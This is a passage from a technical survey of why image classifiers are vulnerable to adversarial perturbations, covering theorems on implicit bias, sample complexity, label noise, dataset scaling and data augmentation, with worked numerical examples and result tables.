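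An attacker now changes every unused coordinate by ε, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε, so any ε above 0.01 flips the classification of an input with a margin of 1. The weights on the unused coordinates don't affect standard accuracy, so no amount of test data from the distribution could reveal the problem. The altered input lies off the data manifold, as in the attacks discussed earlier.

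Training does not remove the leftover weights either. For a linear classifier, each example's gradient is proportional to the input, which is zero in the unused coordinates, so the weights there keep their initial values however long training continues and however many examples it uses.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* contains a theorem about this situation. In the theorem, the two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at w* and −w*, where w* is non-zero in only k of the d coordinates. The data vary only in those k coordinates. The Bayes-optimal decision depends only on the sign of w*·x, so every linear classifier with the right weights on the k useful coordinates is Bayes-optimal, whatever its other weights are. These classifiers agree on every input that can occur but may disagree on others.

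The theorem concerns gradient descent on the true average loss, which amounts to training with unlimited data. The model is linear, the loss is convex and of a standard type, and the starting weights are random Gaussian numbers. If w* is longer than a certain constant, then with high probability gradient descent converges to a Bayes-optimal rule whose adversarial risk is at least 0.95 for any budget per coordinate of at least

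$$\varepsilon=\frac{2\|w^*\|_2^2}{\sqrt{d-k}}.$$

Adversarial risk here is the share of inputs on which a permitted perturbation makes the classifier wrong without changing the answer of the reference rule w*. The theorem gives the standard risk as zero, which must mean zero above the unavoidable minimum, because the two Gaussian clouds overlap. The perturbation budget required for the attack shrinks as the number of unused coordinates grows. With 10,000 unused coordinates, the theorem's starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so they are typically far larger than the 0.01 in the example, which makes the attack even easier.

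For a linear model, the defect is easy to repair. One can start the weights at zero or use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. The unused weights get no gradient from the data, so weight decay shrinks them toward zero.

### When the data vary a little in every direction

Real photographs probably vary at least slightly in every direction, which would leave only one best linear rule. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* shows that, under its definition of risk, a learner that exactly finds a unique Bayes-optimal rule needs no adversarial training, but one that comes very close can still be almost completely vulnerable. A second theorem gives linear classifiers whose error rate is within 0.02 of the minimum but whose adversarial risk is at least 0.95.

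For example, if every coordinate has random variation with standard deviation 1 and w* has length 3, the optimal rule errs on 0.13% of inputs. Including 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, each with a weight of ±0.01, adds a little noise to the score and raises the error rate to 0.22%. A typical score is 9, but changing each irrelevant coordinate by 0.18, less than a fifth of its standard deviation, can move the score by 18 and flip nearly every answer.

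In this example the hypothesis is true in a narrow sense, because the vulnerable classifier fits slightly worse than the optimal one. But the difference in test error is so small that an ordinary comparison of networks would hardly reveal it.

### Why gradient descent can choose the fragile network

In the linear case, the unused weights came from the starting point. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units can become fragile from any starting point. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

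Vardi and colleagues illustrate the idea with 10,000 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions. Each input has the value 100 in a different coordinate and zero in all the others. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per training input, both output exactly the correct label for every input.

In the robust network, each unit has a weight of 0.02 on its own coordinate and a bias of −1, so it is active only when that coordinate exceeds 50. A perturbation shorter than 50 cannot switch off the right unit or switch on any other.

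The fragile network has weights of 0.01 and no bias, so every unit responds to any positive value. An attacker takes an input with the label +1 and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite class. Each corresponding unit contributes −0.0004, and together they lower the output by 2, from +1 to −1. The perturbation has a length of only about 2.8.

Gradient descent tends towards networks like the fragile one because it favours small parameters. Earlier work had shown that once a network of this type classifies every training example correctly, continued training with a logistic or exponential loss turns its parameters θ towards a stationary point of the problem

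$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where N is the network's output. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias, since nothing in the loss asks for it. The fragile network satisfies the constraints with smaller weights and no biases. For a linear classifier without a bias term, minimising the weights also maximises the distance from the training points to the boundary, but in networks with a hidden layer the two aims can conflict.

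The general theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The m training inputs have length √d, and neither class is a negligible share of them. They must also be nearly perpendicular and few in number:

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)},$$

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. A single direction, the sum of all training inputs multiplied by their labels, then flips every training example when subtracted from the positive ones and added to the negative ones. The required length is of the order of √(d/m). By contrast, a sufficiently wide robust network exists that classifies the same examples correctly and withstands perturbations of the order of √d.

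The theorem holds for any width and any starting point that leads to zero training loss. It covers only the training examples and does not establish low test error. For random inputs, it also limits m to about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions.

Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets, with up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the training points had output margins close to the smallest in the set, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the network's predictions on all of these points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, they trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice.

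The labels in these experiments were assigned at random. No feature of a new input could predict its label, so the networks cannot have become vulnerable by learning fragile features that generalise. The attack direction depends only on the training set, so different networks trained on the same data can share adversarial examples without sharing predictive features. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks is therefore weaker evidence for the account of Ilyas and colleagues than it might seem.

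### Averaging many features into one

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a related result for networks that also classify new data almost perfectly. Their result holds after a finite number of gradient descent steps. The data form k clusters whose centres are perpendicular and lie at distance √d from the origin, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, which contain similar numbers of clusters.

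A robust network could assign a separate hidden unit to each cluster. Gradient descent instead gives all the units for one class almost the same weights, proportional to the sum of that class's cluster centres. This works on clean inputs because an input from any positive cluster overlaps with the positive sum and hardly at all with the negative one. But an attacker can move the input slightly away from every centre of its own class and slightly towards every centre of the other class at once, and the effects of these small movements add up in the network's output.

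When the classes have equal numbers of clusters, the label flips at a distance of about √(d/k). With d = 3,072 dimensions and k = 10 clusters, as in one of the experiments, that is about 17.5. A boundary midway between two cluster centres would be about 39 from each, more than twice as far, and the gap grows with the number of clusters.

The proof requires small starting weights, a very small learning rate, and a hidden layer whose width is proportional to k. Li and colleagues also fixed the output weights and trained only the hidden layer. The proof needs at least on the order of k⁷ training examples and k¹⁰ dimensions. For ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion, so the experiment with 3,072 dimensions is probably far outside the theorem's range, but Li and colleagues still found the same averaging there.

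Li and colleagues proved that training with finer labels removes the averaging. If the network is trained to predict the cluster, gradient descent gives each cluster its own units, and merging the predictions into two classes produces a classifier that withstands perturbations of the order of √d. The finer labels alone do not guarantee this, since other networks can label every cluster correctly and still be fragile. The robustness here also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which favours the robust solution.

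Li and colleagues also tested training with finer labels on real images. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten labels were more accurate on the two-way task under PGD attack than networks trained on only two. Ten labels are still far from enough to make a CIFAR-10 network robust, since the standard network of Ilyas and colleagues was trained on all ten and kept only 4.5% accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on real images combine many local, meaningful features into a single fragile one. If so, some of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues attribute to the data may come from training instead.

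## Small samples, noisy labels and larger datasets

Gradient descent can produce a fragile classifier even with unlimited data. Real training sets are also finite, and some of their labels are wrong. Either defect can make a classifier easy to attack while barely changing its standard accuracy.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for standard and for robust accuracy in a model simple enough to solve. The model has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, with centres at θ* and −θ* in d dimensions. Each input is its class's centre plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Each centre is at distance √d from the origin, so its coordinates typically have magnitude about 1, and σ can be as large as a constant times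 d^(1/4).

The learner does not know θ*. It reverses the sign of every training input labelled −1, averages all n inputs, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough, with high probability, for an error rate of at most 1% on unmodified inputs. To keep the error rate at 1% when an attacker can change every coordinate by ε, it is enough to have

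$$n\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples, where c is a constant and ε lies between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For a fixed budget, this number grows with the square root of the dimension, while the number needed for standard accuracy stays at one.

For a numerical example, take d = 10,000 and σ = 5, and let every coordinate of θ* be +1 or −1. A single coordinate points to the right class only 58% of the time. A classifier trained on one example is still wrong on only about one new input in 20,000. With its weights scaled to length 1, it gives new inputs an average score of 19.6 on the correct side, and the noise in that score has a standard deviation of 5. But an attacker who changes each coordinate by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can move the score by about 40. The best rule, which uses θ* itself as its weights, gives an average score of 100, and the same attack moves it by only 50. (This budget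 is above the range in the theorem, but one can calculate the error rates directly.)

| Training examples | Error without attack | Error under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | practically 0 | about 43% |
| 10 | practically 0 | about 0.4% |
| 25 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

In a million dimensions, with σ raised in proportion to d^(1/4), one example still gives about the same standard accuracy, but it takes about 60 examples instead of 10 to bring the error under attack below 1%.

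The two numbers differ because weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a new input, the errors in the weights are multiplied by independent noise, and the products largely cancel. An attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of the corresponding weight, so the effects of the errors add up. Averaging more examples shrinks the errors until the true signal in the weights outweighs what the attacker can gain from the errors.

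### No algorithm can avoid the cost

No learning algorithm can do much better than simple averaging. Schmidt and colleagues let the coordinates of θ* be random and considered how well they could be estimated from n examples. The best estimate is the average w, shrunk towards zero. If every coordinate of this estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can beat chance on average. Every algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, which is nearly the number that suffices for averaging. The perturbation depends only on the training data, as in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues, but here it works against every classifier trained on them.

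The lower bound has loose constants. With the budget of 0.5 and the noise level of the example, it rules out learning from a single training sample only when the dimension is nearly four million or more. The bound also assumes that the algorithm must work for almost any θ*. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior knowledge of which centres are likely could need less data, and that the noise in real image datasets may be much smaller than in their model.

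In this model, a poor fit does cause vulnerability, but test error is a bad measure of fit. The classifier trained on one example has almost no test error, even though its weights are far from θ*.

### Sample size in image experiments

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took considerably more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough to show both accuracies levelling off, and standard accuracy did so with far fewer images.

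On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new images. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without attack and only 47% under attack, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class centre slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example for both. This rounding is the same thresholding that makes black-and-white digits easy to defend. Adding a thresholding layer to MNIST networks sharply reduced the number of images needed for robustness,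 but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

These experiments concern adversarial training. In the two-Gaussian model, ordinary averaging also becomes robust with enough data, because it converges to θ*. Standard training of neural networks has no such guarantee. Training on a million synthetic faces did not make Richardson and Weiss's networks significantly more robust. More data may be necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

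### Wrong labels that a network memorises

Large networks can fit every label in a training set, including wrong ones, and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues argued in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) that it is much less benign when an attacker can perturb the images. A network that memorises a wrong label misclassifies that training image and may also misclassify images in a small region around it. Few test images fall in such regions, so test error hardly changes, but an attacker can push nearby images into them.

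Their theorem assumes that small balls of radius ρ cover a share c₁ of the data distribution, that each ball contains inputs of only one true class, and that no ball is too improbable. Each training label is flipped independently with a small probability. Once the training set is large enough, every ball is very likely to contain at least one mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so any classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate of at least c₁ under attacks with a budget of 2ρ.

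For example, suppose that 100 equally probable balls cover all the data and that 1% of the labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training examples, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that an attacker can fool the classifier on every input. The classifier could still have a test error of zero, since it only has to be wrong at the mislabelled points themselves. More data makes the classifier more vulnerable here, because each new wrong label adds another point where it is wrong. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) strengthens the guarantee for large samples, but reports that naturally occurring label errors were less harmful in experiments than uniformly random ones.

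The theorem is hard to apply to photographs. Two different photographs of dogs usually differ by much more than 8/255 in many of their pixels, so most balls of about that size would contain only one image. Covering the distribution would take an enormous number of balls, and the required training set grows with that number. Sanyal and colleagues accept that real classifiers are far more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them.

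Benign overfitting can also harm robustness without isolated points of error. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear regression with more parameters than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the noisy data exactly, and a standard choice is the shortest. Hao and Zhang proved that this choice is always vulnerable to adversarial perturbations when the overfitting is benign, even if the true function is robust. Ridge regression penalises long weight vectors instead of fitting the data exactly, but under certain conditions no penalty strength makes both the standard and the adversarial risk small.

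### Experiments with wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues tested their idea on a task they call toy-MNIST. They made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a fully connected network on these images and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 64/255.

The revised version of *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) gives results for three levels of noise in the images. With a variance of 0.1, the images of each digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With a variance of 0.5, it memorised them all, and adversarial error rose more than test error did. The contrast between the two errors was clearest with a variance of 0.3, where test error stayed very low but adversarial error rose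 rapidly once the network began to memorise the wrong labels.

The order of events during training supports this explanation. By iteration 20, the network had learned the correctly labelled images but not the wrong labels. It had far fewer adversarial examples then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted all the labels. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's hidden representations, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images.

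At a variance of 0.3, two noisy copies of the same digit are typically about 22 apart in pixel space (Euclidean distance), while the attack can move an image by at most 7, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The copies therefore cannot have been close, and memorising the labels must have distorted the network's boundary over a much wider area than the small balls in the theorem. The experiment is good evidence that memorisation harms robustness, but the theorem does not explain how memorisation caused the harm here.

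Sanyal and colleagues found the same pattern on the full MNIST dataset and, with three common architectures, on CIFAR-10. As the share of random labels increased, adversarial error rose sharply while test error grew much more slowly.

Adversarial training prevents some of this memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, a normally trained network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, so the adversarially trained network still memorised nearly nine out of ten wrong labels.

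Adversarial training also failed to fit some correctly labelled but unusual images, which look much like labelling mistakes during training. Similar images occur in the test set, so Sanyal and colleagues see this failure as part of the reason adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. When they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of Euclidean length 1, its accuracy on unmodified images fell from 99.98% to 86.03% on the training set and from 95.25% to 81.62% on the test set.

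They found mislabelled images in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, which normally trained networks had memorised. They also concluded that removing wrong labels would not be enough to make a network robust. The results on synthetic faces and digits support this conclusion, since the networks trained on them were vulnerable even though practically all the labels agreed with the optimal rule.

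### Attacks that keep the true label

A perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction may also change the right answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the prediction but leaves the true score, and therefore the probability of each label, unchanged.

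In a linear problem, the true score is w*·x for some unknown weights w*, and the trained classifier uses other weights ŵ. A consistent perturbation must be perpendicular to w*, so it can exploit only the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w*, written ŵ⊥. For a Euclidean budget ε, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

$$\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|_2\ \ge\ |\hat w\cdot x|.$$

If the classifier has found the right direction, ŵ⊥ is zero and no consistent attack can succeed, so consistent attacks isolate the damage due to imperfect learning. In the two-Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, a classifier trained on one example has weights almost entirely perpendicular to θ*, and a consistent attack on a typical input needs a length of about 20. With 25 examples, the required length rises to about 100. Without the restriction to consistent attacks, it rises only from about 20 to 71.

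The distinction matters because standard robust error can be high even for a perfect classifier. Suppose that inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates and a typical length of 1, and that the label depends on the sign of w*·x. Nearly every input then lies within 0.1 of the true boundary, so a perturbation of that length can change the true label of almost any input. A classifier whose direction has a correlation of 0.99 with w* errs on only 4.5% of unmodified inputs, but by the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues, a consistent attack of length 0.1 exists for 57% of inputs. If the attack budget and the correlation stay fixed, that share approaches 100% as the dimension grows.

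Vilucchio and colleagues measure two kinds of error under consistent attack. Consistent robust error includes inputs that the classifier already got wrong, while consistent boundary error includes only those it got right before the attack and wrong after it. To study overparameterisation, they give the classifier features made by transforming a smaller set of hidden variables, and let the numbers of features, variables and examples grow in fixed proportions.

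Adding parameters can improve a classifier's overall robustness while making it more vulnerable on particular subsets of inputs. Both trends can reverse when overparameterisation becomes extreme. These results contradict the simple view that extra capacity makes a model fragile because it can fit noise, at least for linear classifiers with Gaussian data.

### Smoothness and the number of parameters

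Theorists have also asked how large a model must be to fit noisy data without becoming unstable. They measure stability by the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, as in the bound for smooth generators. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a law of robustness that Bubeck and Sellke proved for data distributions that satisfy an isoperimetric condition. Under this law, a model needs many more than about nd parameters to fit n noisy examples in d dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million.

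The law gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit, but a large model need not be smooth. Vardi and colleagues found that gradient descent produced fragile networks at every width they tried. Even a smooth fit to the training examples might not be robust on new ones, and More and colleagues set out to connect smooth fitting with this kind of robustness.

They start with an inequality for squared loss. Let ν be the part of the labels' variance that no function of the input can predict, R the average loss on the unmodified training examples, and ρ the attacker's Euclidean budget. The loss under attack is then higher on new data than on the training set by at least

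$$\nu-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2.$$

A smooth function that fits every noisy label has low training loss even under attack, because its output cannot change much within the perturbation budget. Its loss on new data is at least ν. With ν = 0.25, R = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap between the two losses is at least 0.24. Nearly all of that gap comes from unpredictable labels and would exist without an attacker, so the inequality is of little use for understanding adversarial examples.

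More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that earlier work had found without considering robust generalisation. The bound holds for arbitrary distributions, but it is very weak for images. With n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and doubling the number of images hardly changes it. For functions with a small loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget and the size of the loss. These results explicitly connect smoothness to robust generalisation, but they do not predict how much a larger network or dataset would help on photographs.

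### Models trained on up to 22 billion images

The largest comparison of training datasets comes from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 published image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on ImageNet classification. They used six categories of attack:

- random perturbations
- two kinds of geometric mask laid over the picture
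- manipulations with objects from the COCO photograph collection
- the corruptions of the ImageNet-C benchmark
- the artistic renderings of ImageNet-R

The attacker had no access to a model's gradients or parameters but could make changes of any size. Many changes were plainly visible, but people could still recognise the pictures. Six participants each averaged above 93% at every difficulty level of one of the mask attacks, although they chose among only ten classes.

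Zimmerli and colleagues averaged each model's attack success rate over the six categories. This average fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. On their fitted line for data, the success rate drops from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion. Even this modest effect may be an overestimate, because models trained on more images also tended to be bigger (correlation 0.59) and the line doesn't account for model size.

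How the images were selected seemed to matter as well. The largest version of DINOv2, trained without labels on a curated collection, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models came close, but with about 155 times as much training data. Most CLIP models, trained on images and captions collected from the web, did worse than expected for the size of their datasets, though more data almost always helped within a single CLIP architecture. DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in architecture and training method, so the difference cannot be attributed to curation alone.

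None of this directly tests the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns the worst perturbation within a small budget. Zimmerli and colleagues applied the same kinds of visible change to every model, without searching for the perturbation most harmful to each one. A model that these attacks rarely fool could still have almost no robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Their results are better evidence about off-distribution error, which fell somewhat as datasets grew. It probably fell because a collection of billions of images already contains many drawings, partly hidden objects and poor photographs, so some of these attacks no longer produce images far from the training distribution.

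## Augmentation in standard training

Most practitioners cannot collect billions of photographs, so they enlarge their training sets by altering the images they already have. This augmentation usually improves accuracy on unmodified images, but the network then fits the augmented distribution, which can differ from the distribution of images it is used on. If poor fit causes vulnerability, a network should become harder to attack when augmentation lowers its test error and easier to attack when augmentation moves the training images away from real photographs. These predictions conflict for augmentations that do both.

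### Three augmentations on CIFAR-10

Eghbal-zadeh, Koutini and colleagues (2020), in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, trained 50-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, each with one of three kinds of augmentation. One kind, classical augmentation, makes changes that clearly leave the class intact. For this kind, they used horizontal flips, shifts of a few pixels, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes of up to 25% in brightness, contrast and saturation.

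Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

$$\tilde x=(1-m)\,x_i+m\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=(1-m)\,y_i+m\,y_j,$$

where m is a random number, in this experiment spread evenly between 0 and 1. With m = 0.3, a cat and a truck become a double exposure with the label "70% cat, 30% truck".

The third kind replaces a training image with an artificial one of the same class. The artificial images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generative model trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones.

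Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues varied the augmentation probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained three networks at each setting. They attacked every network using PGD with 10 or 100 steps and Euclidean budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. They report adversarial risk, the share of test images that a network misclassifies under attack.

Classical augmentation gave the lowest test error, 5.39% at a probability of 0.8. Mixup lowered test error by less, and GAN images hardly changed it. But mixup clearly raised adversarial risk under all four attacks, while classical augmentation and GAN images lowered it somewhat. An augmentation can therefore improve accuracy while reducing robustness.

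The differences shrank as the attacks became stronger, because all the networks were vulnerable. Adversarial risk did not rise with the probability of classical augmentation under 10 steps of PGD. It did under 100 steps, but stayed well below Mixup's. Part of the apparent benefit of classical augmentation may therefore come from stopping the attack too early. In the maximum norm, however, more classical augmentation was associated with lower risk.

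The result for GAN images is the least certain. *Adversarial Robustness in Data Augmentation* (Eghbal-zadeh, Koutini and colleagues, 2020), an earlier workshop version, reported nearly the opposite. In that version, GAN images used alone improved test accuracy and made the networks more vulnerable to most of the attacks. The two versions agree about Mixup and classical augmentation.

### Random points near an image

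To find out why the augmentations differ, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues measured how often a network changes its prediction close to an image. For each image x, they drew n = 1,000 random points y₁, …, yₙ at a fixed Euclidean distance ε and computed

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\,[\,f(x)\neq f(y_j)\,],$$

the share of points to which the network f gives a different label from x. They call the average over all images the prediction-change stress. It was lowest around unaltered training images. Around test images, the augmentations hardly differed at a probability of 0.1, but at higher probabilities Mixup gave the most stress, in line with its higher adversarial risk.

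They present this average as an approximation of the probability that some point at that distance changes the prediction. In high dimensions the two can differ greatly. If 1% of the random points around a CIFAR-10 image cross a flat boundary, then by the half-space formula the boundary is only about 0.04ε away, and an attacker who can move the image by up to ε can easily cross it.

Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) later confirmed the discrepancy in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, where they computed the same quantity under the name decision-function roughness. On CIFAR-10, about 0.3% to 1% of random points at a distance of 0.1 changed the prediction, while PGD with the same budget fooled the networks on roughly half of the test images or more. The measure still correlated strongly with adversarial risk, as expected if both depend on the distance to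 the boundary, so it describes the vulnerability but does not explain its cause.

The 2020 paper also used influence scores, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more. The score of a training image x for a test image x′ is

$$I(x,x')=-\nabla_\theta L(x')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x),$$

where the gradients show how the loss on each image responds to the network's parameters θ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues computed these scores for 200 test images and their adversarial versions. Augmented training images had a wider spread of scores than unaltered ones, so they could raise or lower the loss by more. The likely reason is that the network sees the same unaltered images again and again, until their loss and gradients are small, whereas each augmented image is new.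 This pattern held for all three augmentations, so it cannot explain why Mixup harmed robustness and classical augmentation did not.

### Five methods, alone and combined

Several papers reported that Mixup and similar methods improve robustness. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues noticed that these papers always combined the new method with classical augmentation and tested only one augmentation probability. The original Mixup experiments also measured robustness with FGSM, a weak attack.

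The 2024 experiments therefore tested five methods both alone and together with classical augmentation, at ten probabilities from 0.1 to 1. Besides Mixup, these were:

- Manifold Mixup, which blends the hidden representations of two images
- CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another
- CutOut, which blanks out a square of 16 by 16 pixels
- images from a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps

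The networks were 18-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table shows the overall trends compared with no augmentation.

| Method | Robustness, alone | Accuracy, alone | Robustness, with classical | Accuracy, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Much better | Much better | – | – |
| Mixup | Much worse | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Much better |
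| Manifold Mixup | Much worse | Much better | Slightly better | Much better |
| CutMix | Much worse | Much better | Slightly better | Much better |
| CutOut | Slightly worse | Slightly better | Much better | Much better |
| Diffusion images | Unchanged | Much worse | Slightly better | Slightly better |

The entries for diffusion images are uncertain. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also mention a slight gain in robustness when these images are used alone, and they contradict themselves on whether accuracy rises or falls.

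The table suggests why Mixup, Manifold Mixup and CutMix seem to improve robustness when combined with flips and rotations, even though they reduce it when used alone. Classical augmentation by itself made networks much more robust than no augmentation, but adding any of the three methods reduced this to a slight improvement. That improvement remained only because the benefit of classical augmentation outweighed the harm from the added method. A study that doesn't test the two separately can easily credit the improvement to the added method.

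CutMix and Manifold Mixup, each used alone, also lowered test error and raised vulnerability. Mixup alone slightly raised test error in these experiments, but it had lowered test error in the 2020 experiments, which used a larger network.

All these differences concern very small perturbations. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose budgets of 1/255 in the maximum norm and 0.1 in the Euclidean norm because they were just large enough to separate the methods. At 8/255, the attack fooled every CIFAR-10 network on more than 99% of the images, so augmentation in standard training gave no useful protection.

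### What augmentation probability does

Raising the probability from 0.1 to 1 made networks trained with Mixup, Manifold Mixup or CutMix alone steadily less robust. The change was slight with CutOut. Combining a method with classical augmentation usually weakened the effect.

For a given augmentation method, the distribution gap is proportional to the augmentation probability. If D is the distribution of original images and A that of altered ones, a network with augmentation probability p trains on the mixture (1 − p)D + pA. The gap can be measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. The distance between the mixture and D is p times the distance between A and D.

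For the three mixing methods, a wider gap was associated with greater vulnerability, as the hypothesis predicts for an augmentation gap. Classical augmentation also widens the gap, but networks trained with it were more robust than networks trained without augmentation. In the GAN experiments, a network trained at a probability of 1 was trained on no real photographs, yet its adversarial risk under 10-step attacks was no higher. The size of the gap alone therefore does not determine vulnerability, and the kind of alteration must also matter.

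Harmful augmentations may produce images full of fragile features. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues compared 10,000 augmented images from each method with two sets that Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt, one using a robust network and the other, the fragile set, using a standard network. They converted every image into 100 numbers that summarise a pretrained network's response to it, then found each augmented image's nearest neighbour among the other augmented images and the two rebuilt sets. The nearest neighbour came from the fragile set in 53% of cases for Mixup and 54% for CutMix, compared with 13% for classical augmentation.

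The comparison is weaker than it looks, and these percentages may mainly reflect how far each method scatters its images. Most classically augmented images had another augmented image as their nearest neighbour, which lowers the shares with fragile and robust neighbours. CutMix images were also the most likely to have a neighbour in the robust set (30%, compared with 9% for classical augmentation). The ratio of fragile to robust neighbours was lower for CutMix (1.8) than for CutOut (2.8), although CutMix did much more harm.

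### Keeping some images close to the original

A different explanation concerns how often an augmentation leaves an image almost unchanged. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, assume that an augmentation can turn an image x into any image within some positive distance γ of it:

$$P(\tilde x=x+\delta\mid x)>0\quad\text{for every } \|\delta\|_2\le\gamma,$$

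where P is a probability density. They connect this condition with flat minima. A minimum is flat if the training loss stays the same when the network's parameters change by a small amount in any direction.

Yoo and Yoon argue that, near a given image, a small change to the input has the same effect on the network's output as some small change to its parameters. A network with zero loss on all the nearby augmented images therefore keeps zero loss under small changes to its parameters. In their second theorem, they conclude that the least flat zero-loss solution for the augmented data is at least as flat as the least flat one for the original data. They also bound the error on a new distribution by the sum of the loss on the augmented training images, the total variation distance between the original and new distributions, and a complexity term that shrinks as γ grows.

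The theorem compares worst cases and does not determine which solution gradient descent finds. The first step replaces the network with a linear approximation. The bound is also of little use against attacks. If adversarial examples never occur among ordinary photographs, the total variation distance is 1, which adds no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Yoo and Yoon tested the idea on five augmentations. AugMix and PixMix blend an image with altered copies or other pictures, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations. DeepAug and StyleAug change the image's style by passing it through another network. The table shows how many augmented CIFAR-100 images stayed within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from their originals, and each network's error under a Euclidean PGD attack. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

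| Training | Images within 0.5 | Error under attack: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five | – | 77.7% | 98.7% | 57.9% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 70.7% | 92.8% | 61.1% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 76.3% | 95.9% | 58.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 65.2% | 90.1% | 63.6% |
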